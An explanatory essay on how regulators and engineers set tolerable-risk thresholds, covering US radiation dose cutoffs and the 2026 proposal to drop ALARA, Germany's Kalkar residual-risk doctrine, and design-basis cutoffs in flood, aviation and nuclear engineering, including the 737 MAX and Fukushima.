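In 1988 the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Energy Agency judged a radiation dose of some tens of microsieverts a year to be trivial. They reasoned that people seem to disregard an annual risk of death between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million, which corresponded to 10 to 100 microsieverts a year on the risk estimates of the time. They got a similar range by taking a few per cent of the natural background dose, which is about 2,000 microsieverts a year. Because one person may be exposed to several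 exempt sources, the agencies allowed each source only about 10 microsieverts a year.

Scientists have since raised their estimate of the risk per unit of dose about fivefold, but regulators have kept the 10-microsievert figure. In its 1992 document, HSE assumed that a dose of one millisievert carries a 1 in 20,000 risk of fatal cancer, which makes the risk from 10 microsieverts about 1 in 2 million. This is still within the range that the agencies thought people disregard.

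The NRC tried to introduce a much higher cutoff. In 1985 Congress had asked the agency for a way to exempt very weakly radioactive waste, and in July 1990 the agency announced a broader policy on practices it considered "below regulatory concern". It would consider exempting a practice if nobody received more than 10 millirem a year from it, the same figure Weinberg had derived from the limits of measurement. For consumer products and other practices that could reach many people, the limit was 1 millirem. The sum of everyone's doses from a practice also had to stay below 1,000 person-rem a year.

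By the HSE conversion, a dose of 10 millirem a year gives a lifetime risk of about 3.5 in 10,000, well above the 1 in 10,000 that the Environmental Protection Agency presumes acceptable for air pollutants. A combined dose of 1,000 person-rem a year would cause about one death every two years. That limit applied to each exempted practice separately.

Under the policy, some radioactive waste could have gone to ordinary landfills and some slightly radioactive metal into recycled goods. Environmental groups, state governments and members of Congress objected. The name also let critics reply that the public was concerned even if the regulator was not. In 1991 the NRC suspended the policy and tried to negotiate an agreement, but the main environmental groups refused to take part. Congress revoked the policy in the Energy Policy Act of 1992 and let states regulate low-level waste that the NRC might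 later exempt. The NRC has continued to grant exemptions case by case, without a general cutoff.

### The proposal to drop ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), and to consider fixed limits instead. In response, the commission proposed in July 2026 to drop ALARA but not the linear no-threshold model.

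The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered relying on limits alone, a system it called "go/no-go", but found no scientific basis for one. A limit alone can prevent injuries such as skin burns, which do not occur below a known dose. For cancer, the commission cited a 2020 analysis that concluded that a safe threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem, while the limit for workers is 5 rem a year. The commission also found no alternative to the linear model that was ready for use in regulation.

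It therefore objects to how people have applied ALARA. It says the test of reasonableness has gradually become an expectation that licensees will adopt any available means of cutting a dose. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the duty to a rule that drivers on a 55-mile-an-hour road must also go "as slow as reasonably achievable", according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). The comparison helps his case less than it appears to, because most American states do require drivers to slow down when conditions make the posted limit unsafe, and leave them to judge what speed is reasonable.

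The commission proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach" that requires more precautions at higher doses. Employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 100 millirem a year and monitor the doses of those who might receive more than 500. Both requirements already exist, as the legal news site Mondaq (2026) reports. Training and monitoring can help workers avoid radiation, but neither obliges an employer to reduce a dose within the limit.

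An operator could satisfy the rule for public exposure by ignoring projected doses below 25 millirem a year and doing a cost-benefit analysis for higher doses. Forthcoming guidance would value each person-rem avoided at about $5,200 in 2014 dollars, or roughly $10 million per death prevented. If shielding cost $50,000 and would spare workers 5 person-rem, its benefit would be $26,000 and the employer could leave it out. With a British disproportion factor of 3, the benefit would count as $78,000 and the employer would have to install the shielding.

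The proposal would keep the main limits but loosen some other numbers. Workers could receive 10 rem in one year if they stayed within 25 rem over five years. The constraint on radioactive emissions would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year. The commission estimates that this would raise the risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 4 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). The estimate is for a hypothetical person living at the edge of the site, and the commission expects actual doses to be far lower.

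The table applies the HSE conversion to the main doses in the debate.

| Annual dose | Where it appears | Risk of fatal cancer from each year's dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millirem | International figure for a trivial dose | 1 in 2 million |
| 10 millirem | 1990 exemption policy and present emissions constraint | 1 in 200,000 |
| 25 millirem | Proposed cutoff for analysing public doses | 1 in 80,000 |
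| 100 millirem | US limit for the public | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2 rem | International recommendation for workers, on average | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 rem | US limit for workers | 1 in 400 |

The proposed cutoff for public doses is 25 times the international trivial dose and two and a half times the level that Congress rejected in 1992. It would have a narrower effect than the 1990 policy, because the source of the radiation would still be licensed and subject to the limit. But an operator whose emissions gave 20 millirem a year to each of 10,000 people would not have to consider any reduction. The combined dose of 200 person-rem would cause about $1 million of harm a year by the commission's own valuation.

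Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues that the change would remove the incentive to maintain practices that have kept doses very low. He would improve ALARA instead, because he thinks its critics mistake it for a duty to reduce doses regardless of cost. The group's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* also objects to dropping ALARA while keeping the linear model. Under that model, every additional dose adds some risk, so a dose just below the limit is nearly as harmful as one just above it.

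The public comment period closed on 31 August, and Michigan Public reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027. WBAA's *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 29 September. The Department of Energy, which sets radiation rules for its own sites, had dropped ALARA in January without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

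### A limit without a duty to go lower

A regulator that relies on a limit alone needs one that is tolerable for people who reach it. Under the HSE conversion, a worker who received 5 rem every year would face an annual risk of 1 in 400, more than twice the level British regulators consider unacceptable. The internationally recommended limit of 2 rem corresponds exactly to that level. McDermott (2026), in *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal*, reports that the NRC earlier decided against adopting the 2 rem limit because workers already received less than that and changing the rules would be costly.

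Low doses under ALARA helped justify keeping a high limit, and the commission would now drop ALARA but keep the limit. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that the United States may need to adopt the international limit if it drops ALARA.

Doses may not rise much in practice. Work in areas with more radiation is slow and expensive because employers must restrict access and carry out more surveys. The nuclear industry's trade association says its members will keep reducing doses, and Nieh expects little change at existing reactors. ALARA may also remain in licence conditions, contracts and state law, as the National Law Review notes. Employers have less incentive to limit doses where higher doses don't add to their costs. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, worries that employers might even reward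 workers for taking higher doses, which would make it harder to tell whether the workers had freely agreed to them.

The strongest argument for dropping the duty is that with a fixed number, designers would know when to stop reducing doses. Nieh thinks this would especially help companies developing small reactors. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, also prefers a number, because people disagree about what is reasonable. Pursuing the lowest possible dose can also cause harm. Higley gives the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a little airborne radioactivity, and risks heat stress that could be worse than the dose.

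The savings the commission could estimate are small, about $10.5 million a year for the industry, the states and the NRC combined. At $5,200 per person-rem, an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year across all American licensees would cancel them and cause about one additional death a year. The commission says that some benefits are too hard to quantify, and faster development of new reactors may be the most important of these. If so, the case for the rule depends on how much ALARA is delaying those reactors, which the estimated savings do not measure.

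The commission could instead have kept ALARA and capped the required spending at its published price per person-rem. An employer would then have to adopt a $500 shield that saved one person-rem, but not a $50,000 one. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, told McDermott that she had expected the NRC to clarify "reasonable" without scrapping the principle. The commission rejected clarification because it doubted that a new explanation would permanently change how inspectors and companies behave when the one it gave in 2021 had not.

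## Germany's Kalkar decision and the risk citizens must bear

British and American nuclear regulators state the risk they will tolerate as an annual probability. German law has no such number and takes its standard from a 1978 decision, in which the Federal Constitutional Court held that citizens must bear the risk that remains once a nuclear plant has every precaution that current science requires. German lawyers call this the residual risk, meaning a risk too remote for the state to have a duty to prevent it. American agencies use the same term for any risk that remains under a rule, which can be large.

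### A farm near the reactor

In December 1972 the authorities in North Rhine-Westphalia granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. This type of reactor runs on plutonium and can produce more fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology" to prevent damage.

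The farmer lost in the first court, but the appeal court in Münster thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for a technology with such serious consequences. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), an abstract of the court's August 1977 decision, the judges found that section 7 violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law to the extent that it allowed fast breeder reactors. They referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

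In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld section 7. The court agreed that only parliament could decide whether Germany should use nuclear power, but held that parliament had done so by passing the act, which also covered breeders. Parliament did not have to declare how much risk it accepted. Kalkar was a prototype, and parliament would not have to decide on wider use of breeders until the 1990s at the earliest. If new dangers became probable before then, it would have a duty to act again.

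### From the duty to protect life to residual risk

The court's reasoning on risk starts from Article 2 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which guarantees the right to life and physical integrity. Lawyers had traditionally understood such rights as protection against the state. Huber's *Risk Decisions in German Constitutional and Administrative Law* traces a wider duty to a 1975 decision on abortion, which required the state to protect life against other people as well. The court later applied this duty to people taken hostage by terrorists and people living near nuclear plants.

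The state's duty can apply even when harm is unlikely. The more serious the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. The judges took this rule from police law, under which officials may intervene at a lower probability to save a life than to save property. They concluded that the probability of a reactor accident must be as low as possible, and lower for accidents with worse consequences.

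The risk cannot be zero, however. Estimates of how often reactors fail depend partly on past events, and the court described all knowledge from experience as approximate, since the next experience may correct it. A law that excluded every conceivable danger with absolute certainty would therefore rule out almost any technology. The judges held that the state must instead rely on estimates guided by "practical reason". If damage is practically excluded according to the best available science, the remaining uncertainty is inescapable, and all citizens must bear it as a "socially adequate" burden.

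The court distinguished residual damage from residual risk. Officials may not license a plant that they expect to cause its neighbours any harm, but they may license one even if they cannot completely rule out an accident.

The remaining risk depends on which precautions the law requires, and the court compared three common legal formulas for setting them. "Generally recognised technical rules" are those most practising engineers accept, so they lag behind new technology. The "state of the art" does not need general recognition. The third formula, used in the Atomic Energy Act, goes further by referring to science as well as technology. If scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet build it, officials must refuse the licence. A German reactor company could not use cost to excuse the absence of a necessary precaution, whereas a British employer can reject one whose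 cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

The judges saw the lack of a fixed standard as an advantage because the required protection would improve as knowledge improved, without a new law each time. They called this the dynamic protection of fundamental rights.

### Danger, precaution and residual risk

German lawyers divide risks into three zones. The first is danger, which in police law means a situation likely enough to cause damage if nobody intervenes. The concept limits police powers. In 1882 a Prussian court ruled that the Berlin police could not restrict the height of a house to preserve the view of a war monument, because a spoiled view was not a danger.

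If officials could act only against danger, they would intervene too late to prevent a reactor accident. The second zone, precaution, therefore covers harm that is less likely or that scientists do not yet understand well enough to predict. Under ordinary police law, officials can usually only investigate a suspected danger, but a reactor company must protect people against it. The third zone is residual risk, where the duty to take precautions ends.

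The case of Wyhl, a planned nuclear plant on the upper Rhine, involved the boundary between precaution and residual risk. The administrative court in Freiburg ruled that the reactor's pressure vessel needed a concrete mantle in case it burst. *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (Winter, 2013) reports that both higher courts overruled this demand as excessive.

The Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for disputes with public authorities, interpreted precaution broadly in its 1985 decision. Officials had to consider possible harm even when science could neither confirm nor rule out its cause. But the court left officials mainly responsible for judging how serious such a risk was. Judges would check whether officials had investigated properly and not arbitrarily, but would not substitute their own view of a scientific dispute.

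In 1989 the court extended this deference to protection against sabotage and other acts by outsiders. Judges could still overturn a licence if the investigation was poor. In 1995 a state court annulled the first permit for the Mülheim-Kärlich plant because the earthquake assessment was flawed, and the annulment became final in 1998. The operator had already built the plant and threatened to claim compensation. It dropped the claim when the state agreed to let it produce the lost electricity at its other plants, which Winter remarks simply extended their lives.

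Aircraft attacks were harder to place in a zone, because past crashes are a poor guide to what terrorists will do. In 2008 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that neighbours of a store for spent nuclear fuel at Brunsbüttel, on the lower Elbe, could sue over its protection against attacks, including the deliberate crash of an airliner. The state court that had first dismissed their case annulled the store's licence in 2013, partly because officials had not properly examined a crash by an Airbus A380. The annulment became final in 2015. Officials could still decide which attacks to plan for, but they could not put an attack in the third zone without examining it.

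Parliament also changed the legal limit on the risk citizens must bear. In 1994 it required new nuclear plants to have armour against aircraft crashes, but Germany never built any new ones, and existing plants were exempt.

### The complaint against the Large Hadron Collider

In 2010 the court considered a claim of a much larger danger. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from the particle physics laboratory CERN, believed that its new collider might create small black holes that would grow and destroy the Earth, perhaps within five years. Germany was one of CERN's 20 member states, and she wanted the courts to make its government press CERN to limit the collider's energy to a level that older machines had already used safely.

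Two lower courts turned her down, and in February 2010 the German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) declined to hear her complaint. Although she had not yet completed the main proceedings in the lower courts, the court did not reject the complaint as premature, because it accepted that a later ruling would be of no use to her if her fears came true.

The complaint failed because she had not shown that there was a danger. A claimant must first give a coherent account of how the harm could happen. She must then show that the state has taken no protective measures, or that its measures are obviously unsuitable or completely inadequate. The judges found that she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as translated in the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

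The size of the harm affected the standard. The court wrote that an event of "apocalyptic" extent must be practically excluded as a consequence of a scientific project. If experts discuss a comprehensible way the project could cause such an event, or cannot fully exclude one, the state must take precautions, and must withdraw from the project if it is taking part.

But under the sliding scale, a greater harm only lowers the probability at which the state must act, and does not show how probable the harm is. The scientists whose warnings she relied on claimed only that nobody had disproved their models, which depended on many uncertain premises. Most physicists who had studied the question, including those who assessed the collider's safety, thought these premises could not hold. The court reasoned that if an unrefuted warning were enough, officials could not separate relevant warnings from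 "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies", and nobody could run large experiments in basic physics.

A rough calculation shows why the judges relied on reasons instead of asking for a number. Suppose officials tolerate a 1 in a million annual chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people, and lower that limit proportionally as the number of deaths rises. For an accident that would kill all 6.9 billion people alive in 2010, the limit would be about 1 in 690 billion a year. Nobody could confirm such a figure from past accidents, so officials would have to rely on physical theory to rule out the event.

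The court's distinction is still a fine one. The state must act on a possibility that experts cannot fully exclude, but not on a theory they have merely failed to refute. The ruling makes sense if a possibility that triggers this duty needs some positive scientific reason behind it. In practice, a layperson challenging the government's assessment has to find experts who can supply that reason, while the government may be helping to pay for the experiment.

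### The nuclear phase-out and the freedom to accept less risk

The Kalkar decision allowed parliament to accept the residual risk of nuclear power but did not oblige it to. In 2002 parliament decided to end nuclear power and gave each plant a fixed quantity of electricity to produce before closing. In 2010 a new government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident a few months later, parliament withdrew the extension and set a closing date for every plant, the last at the end of 2022.

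An ethics commission that advised the government acknowledged that German reactors had not become more dangerous in the meantime, according to *A Farewell to Residual Risk* (Kersten, 2012). The commission argued that people now saw a large accident as a real possibility because one had happened in a technically advanced country, caused by an event that the plant's designers had not prepared for.

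The energy companies complained that the new law violated their property rights. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2016) upheld most of the law. It ruled that parliament could respond to Fukushima by speeding up the phase-out, "even without any new findings as to dangers". The duty to protect life therefore sets a minimum level of protection, and parliament can choose more for political reasons.

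The state may have to compensate companies if it chooses to end nuclear power. The judges found that the phase-out was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the plants, but they objected that it kept two companies from generating much of the electricity they had been allotted in 2002. They also required parliament to make provision for investments that companies had made in reliance on the 2010 extension of plant lifetimes. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the industry about €2.4 billion.

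Kersten finds the timetable paradoxical because parliament treated nuclear power as too risky for Germany yet acceptable for another decade. The delay is easier to defend if parliament was weighing the risk against the cost of replacing the electricity. That would be a political judgment, whereas a finding that the plants were unsafe would have called for closing them at once.

### Who decides what is practically excluded

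The doctrine's critics object first to its vocabulary. In *Grundrechtsschutz, technischer Wandel und Generationenverantwortung*, a study of residual risk and constitutional rights, Lawrence (1989) argues that calling a risk "socially adequate" assumes what a court should prove. The term does not identify which constitutional rule allows the state to impose the risk on someone who objects.

Lawrence also notes that the term covers both unknown risks and known ones that are extremely unlikely. The court's argument about the limits of human knowledge fits the unknown risks better. If engineers calculate that a certain pipe failure has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a meltdown each year, they have identified the risk and could perhaps reduce it. Ignoring it may still be reasonable, but only because of its low probability or the burden of further precautions.

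Another weakness is that courts examine one plant at a time, so each licence could pass the test while the country's total risk kept growing. Nuclear power's share of the public electricity supply rose from about 9 per cent in 1975 to 36 per cent in 1985, when Germany had 19 plants. If each plant had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the annual chance of one somewhere in the country would have been about 1 in 5,000.

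Deference to officials can also weaken the dynamic protection that the court promised. In a brief for neighbours who wanted the Biblis B reactor closed, the lawyer Rülle-Hengesbach (2008) cited an internal note in which the regulator accepted that the plant "of course" did not match the current state of science and technology. She argued that there was therefore no scientific dispute for judges to leave to officials, and that the regulator had adopted its technical expert's opinion without forming its own. These are one side's claims, but there is a real difficulty if an old plant can keep running after science has advanced, because its neighbours then benefit less from the flexible standard than a new plant's neighbours would.

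The best defence of the doctrine is that a numerical risk limit would not remove these disputes, because officials would still have to estimate the probability of an accident. Experts can disagree about such estimates by large factors, as they did over ethylene oxide. The Kalkar judges also feared that a rigid rule would hold back safety, because companies could stop improving their plants once they met it. Officials can adjust precautions faster than parliament can, and they have more technical expertise than judges.

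A numerical limit would still have made it easier for the public to see how much risk officials accept. British regulators published their limits, so anyone could argue that 1 in 10,000 was too high. A German official can declare an accident practically excluded without saying what probability that means.

The court also answered that voters can hold politicians responsible for the risks they accept. Events at both sites partly support this. The courts upheld the first permit for Wyhl, but the state government refused further permits because of continuing protests, and the plant was never finished. Builders completed the Kalkar reactor, but North Rhine-Westphalia's government turned against plutonium technology and refused to let the reactor operate. People living near a plant in a state whose government favoured nuclear power could not count on the same result.

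## Design-basis events and screening cutoffs in engineering

An engineer designing a sea wall needs a numerical standard because the wall must have a definite height. Engineers start by choosing a design basis, the set of events that a structure or plant must withstand. For natural hazards, they usually define it by a return period, such as 10,000 years for a flood. For explosions, aircraft crashes and equipment failures, they more often list the possible accidents and drop those with a probability below a cutoff.

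### From a return period to a wall

A hazard curve gives the annual probability that a flood, gust or earthquake will exceed each possible size. Suppose the sea at some site rises above 3 metres once in 100 years on average, and floods become ten times rarer with each further metre. A designer who chooses an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 reads a height of 5 metres off the curve. Adding a 1-metre safety margin gives a 6-metre wall, which the sea should overtop once in 100,000 years on average.

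The designer may have only a century of records, so most of the curve is extrapolation. The same records might fit a curve on which floods become ten times rarer with every metre and a half of height, and the sea would then overtop the wall once in 10,000 years. If the two curves are equally plausible, the average probability is about 1 in 18,000 a year, which is closer to the worse curve than to the better one.

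The standard behind most American building codes uses a wind expected once in 700 years on average for an ordinary building, and once in 3,000 years for a hospital. For earthquakes, it instead sets a target for the chance of collapse, which for an ordinary building is no more than about 1 per cent in 50 years, or 1 in 5,000 a year.

A large dam above a town often has to safely pass the "probable maximum flood", an estimate of the largest flood that the local weather and terrain could plausibly produce. This estimate has no return period. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many federal dams, aims to keep the expected deaths from a dam's failure below 0.001 a year. A dam whose failure would kill 100 people should therefore fail less than once in 100,000 years on average.

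The North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. A government committee then proposed that the sea defences of central Holland withstand a water level with an annual probability of 1 in 10,000. At Hook of Holland this meant about 5 metres above the national datum, compared with 3.85 metres in 1953. But a dyke can also fail at a lower water level if water seeps underneath it. Since 2017 Dutch law has therefore set standards for the probability of a flood instead of the height of the water. Most of these standards set an annual probability between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000, and they are stricter where a flood would kill more people or destroy more property.

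European regulators generally expect nuclear plants to withstand natural hazards with an annual probability of 1 in 10,000. This is only about three times stricter than the wind standard for an American hospital. But nuclear designers add larger margins, so a plant should usually survive an event somewhat worse than its design basis.

| Structure | What the standard counts | Annual probability | Chance in 60 years |
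|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American building | Wind above the design load | 1 in 700 | 8 per cent |
| American hospital | Wind above the design load | 1 in 3,000 | 2 per cent |
| Central Holland's sea defences, old standard | Water above the design level | 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 per cent |
| European nuclear plant | Natural hazard above the design load | 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 per cent |
| American federal dam that could kill 100 people | Failure of the dam | 1 in 100,000 | 0.06 per cent |

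The chance that a 10,000-year event occurs during a plant's 60-year life is 1 − 0.9999^60, or about 1 in 170. Among 400 plants, roughly the number of power reactors in the world, the chance that at least one experiences such an event in a given year is 1 − 0.9999^400, or about 1 in 25, if the plants are independent. Over 60 years the expected number of events is 2.4, and the chance of at least one is about 91 per cent. These figures cover one type of hazard, so counting floods and earthquakes separately would raise them. One tsunami can strike several plants on the same coast, so their risks are not independent. This lowers the chance that at least one plant is hit in a given year but does not change the expected number hit.

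### Hazards too rare to design for

Reactor designers must also consider nearby accidents, such as a railway explosion or a toxic gas leak from a factory. The NRC's *Evaluation of Potential Accidents* (1981) tells the agency's reviewers to include a type of accident in the design basis if it is expected to expose the public to more than a specified radiation dose more often than about once in 10 million years, and lets them leave out the rest.

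The cutoff applies to the frequency of these radiation doses, which can be much lower than the frequency of the accident that causes them. Suppose that 1,000 gas tankers pass a plant each year, that each has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding nearby, and that 1 explosion in 1,000 would damage the plant badly enough to exceed the dose. Explosions would occur once in 10,000 years, but the frequency for screening would be

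1,000 × 0.0000001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001,

or 1 in 10 million a year, exactly at the cutoff. This partly explains why the figure is so much smaller than the 1 in 10,000 for natural hazards, which counts the hazard and not the damage.

Nobody has enough data on such rare accidents to calculate their frequency accurately. The NRC guide therefore accepts an estimate of about 1 in a million if qualitative arguments show that the realistic figure is lower. Reviewers should also test a model against real accidents where they can. In the example, they could compare the assumed explosion rate with the national accident record for tankers, even though no tanker has ever exploded near a reactor.

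Screening one hazard at a time can remove a large total risk from the analysis. If a plant faces 1,000 independent scenarios, each at the cutoff of 1 in 10 million a year, the chance that at least one occurs is about 1 in 10,000 a year, which equals the commission's target for core damage from all causes. An analyst can also create the problem by dividing hazards too finely. Road explosions with a total frequency of 1 in a million a year would be too frequent to screen out, but if the analyst divided them equally among 20 kinds of cargo, each kind would have a frequency of 1 in 20 million a year and would be screened out.

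The guide tells reviewers to check the combined probability. For example, a plant might be exposed to blast waves from a factory, a railway, a road and a shipping lane, each with a probability of about 1 in 10 million a year. Each might be acceptable alone, but the four together might justify stronger walls. A later NRC version for proposed reactor sites, also titled *Evaluation of Potential Accidents*, says the combination may count as a design-basis event.

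Analysts can reduce the risk that screening leaves out by grouping scenarios with similar effects before they screen them and by limiting the total they discard. In computer models of reactor accidents, they can lower the cutoff tenfold at a time until the estimated core-damage frequency hardly changes. The American standard for these models treats a final change of less than 5 per cent as sufficient. Neither method accounts for scenarios that the analysts failed to identify.

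Adding the frequencies is safe even if the scenarios are related, because the chance that at least one occurs cannot be greater than their sum. Assuming independence is more dangerous within a single scenario. If two pumps each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, an analyst who assumes the failures are independent calculates a one in a million chance that both fail. But if a single flood would disable both pumps, the chance of losing both is at least the chance of the flood.

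### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators allowed for aggregation by starting with a total and dividing it up. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the method to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures in aircraft systems caused a tenth of those accidents. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

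0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001,

or one in a billion per flight hour. The officials used equal shares because checking the combined probability of every hazard had proved impractical. A condition is an outcome, such as the loss of all control over the aircraft's pitch, which many combinations of faults might cause. Using broad conditions helps to stop designers from dividing a danger into pieces small enough to ignore.

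The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and still uses it. Less serious failures can be more frequent.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

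The allowed probability falls a hundredfold with each more severe class of failure. If a hazardous failure killed one person and a catastrophic failure killed 100, the limit for each would be one expected death per 10 million flight hours. The Bureau of Reclamation's guideline for dams works similarly, since a dam that could kill ten times as many people must be ten times less likely to fail.

The aviation figure is less strict than it sounds when applied to a whole fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours. One catastrophic condition at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in that time, and 100 such conditions would be expected to cause nine crashes. The FAA warns that the figures are not goals for the accident rate, and says that experience in service has shown the method to be acceptable. It also accepts a calculated value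 up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion.

The calculation alone is not enough to approve a design. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable, with narrow exceptions such as a failure that physics makes implausible. A backup helps only if the same fault cannot disable it too. Suppose two control computers each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in a given hour is 1 in 10 billion. If 1 per cent of failures disable both, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. Designers therefore have to look for shared causes, such as a software error or a fire in a compartment that holds both computers.

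### The wrong class for the 737 MAX

The limit for a failure depends on how severe the designer thinks it would be. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines that tended to push its nose up when it flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program that turned the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

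Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The company assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser movement, correct it with the controls and, if it continued, switch off the motor causing it. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the vibrating control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the accident crews faced.

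A failure classified as "major" was allowed a probability of up to 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, ten thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure. About 400 MAXs were in service when regulators grounded the aircraft. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, a failure at the "major" limit would occur about 12 times a year across the fleet, compared with about once in 800 years at the catastrophic limit.

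The lower hazard classification also removed other protections. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. The rule against single failures would have prohibited this if Boeing had classified the result as catastrophic. AirInsight, an aviation news site, quotes a finding that the "major" classification meant Boeing did not have to do two detailed analyses of how the system could fail. An accurate estimate of the sensor's reliability would not have corrected the mistake, because Boeing would have compared it with the wrong limit.

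Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption about pilots. The House Transportation Committee majority staff's 2020 *Final Committee Report* found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had considered the result "catastrophic". Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf knew of the test but did not tell the agency, because no rule specifically required them to.

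Investigators disagree about how much of the danger Boeing assessed. The Indonesian report on the first crash says Boeing considered only a three-second activation, which moved the tail by up to 0.81 degrees, and not repeated ones, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). The limit was 2.5 degrees, and the NTSB reports that Boeing did assess MCAS moving the tail that far. On either account, Boeing did not test the combination of repeated movements and confusing warnings. According to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were inconsistent with the "major" class.

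In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document more clearly both failures and the time pilots need to respond to them, and the agency's 2024 guidance implements this requirement. Clearer documentation gives reviewers a better chance of noticing a doubtful assumption, but a failure's severity class still depends partly on a prediction of how pilots will respond under stress.

### The wave at Fukushima

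The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant's design basis for tsunamis was too low. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the plant in the 1960s, it assumed a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, the height of a wave from Chile that had reached a nearby port in 1960. Later reviews raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site that reached about 14 to 15 metres above sea level, while reactors 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres.

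The earthquake had already cut the plant's outside power. The water flooded most of the emergency generators and the electrical panels that distributed their power, many of which were in basements. The fuel in three reactors melted after cooling failed. A generator at reactor 6 that was cooled by air instead of seawater survived and powered reactors 5 and 6, which avoided a meltdown.

TEPCO had evidence that a larger wave was possible. Geologists had found sand that a tsunami in the year 869 had carried far inland. In 2002 a Japanese government panel warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off the coast. It put the chance in any particular stretch at about 6 per cent over 30 years, or roughly 1 in 500 a year, although not every such earthquake would send a large wave to the plant. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used the panel's view to calculate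 a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked for further study and did not build higher defences. The company reported the calculation to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether this evidence was strong enough to require action. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025 because it did not think they could have foreseen such a tsunami. The executives may have had reason to doubt the panel's forecast, but they could still see that the plant had little protection if it was right. Watertight doors and a generator on higher ground would have cost far less than a new sea wall. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, faced a wave of about 13 metres but stood nearly 15 metres above the sea, and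 its reactors shut down safely.

### Preparing for events beyond the design basis

Uncertainty about a hazard curve can justify some preparation even for events that seem rare enough to ignore. In the sea-wall example, the first curve puts the chance of a 9-metre flood at 1 in 100 million a year, and the second puts it at 1 in 1 million. A designer who gives the second curve only a 10 per cent chance of being right should use an average of about 11 in 100 million, eleven times the first curve's estimate. This average doesn't account for the possibility that both curves are wrong.

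A designer can prepare for a 9-metre flood without building a 9-metre wall. In a 2007 framework for licensing reactors, the NRC describes defence in depth as a way to deal with uncertainty. The term means successive measures that prevent an accident or limit the damage if one measure fails. After Fukushima, regulators in many countries asked what would happen if flooding or earthquake shaking exceeded the design basis, and looked for points at which a slightly larger event would cause much more damage. For example, a flood that stops just below a doorway may be harmless, but a few more centimetres of water may disable every generator.

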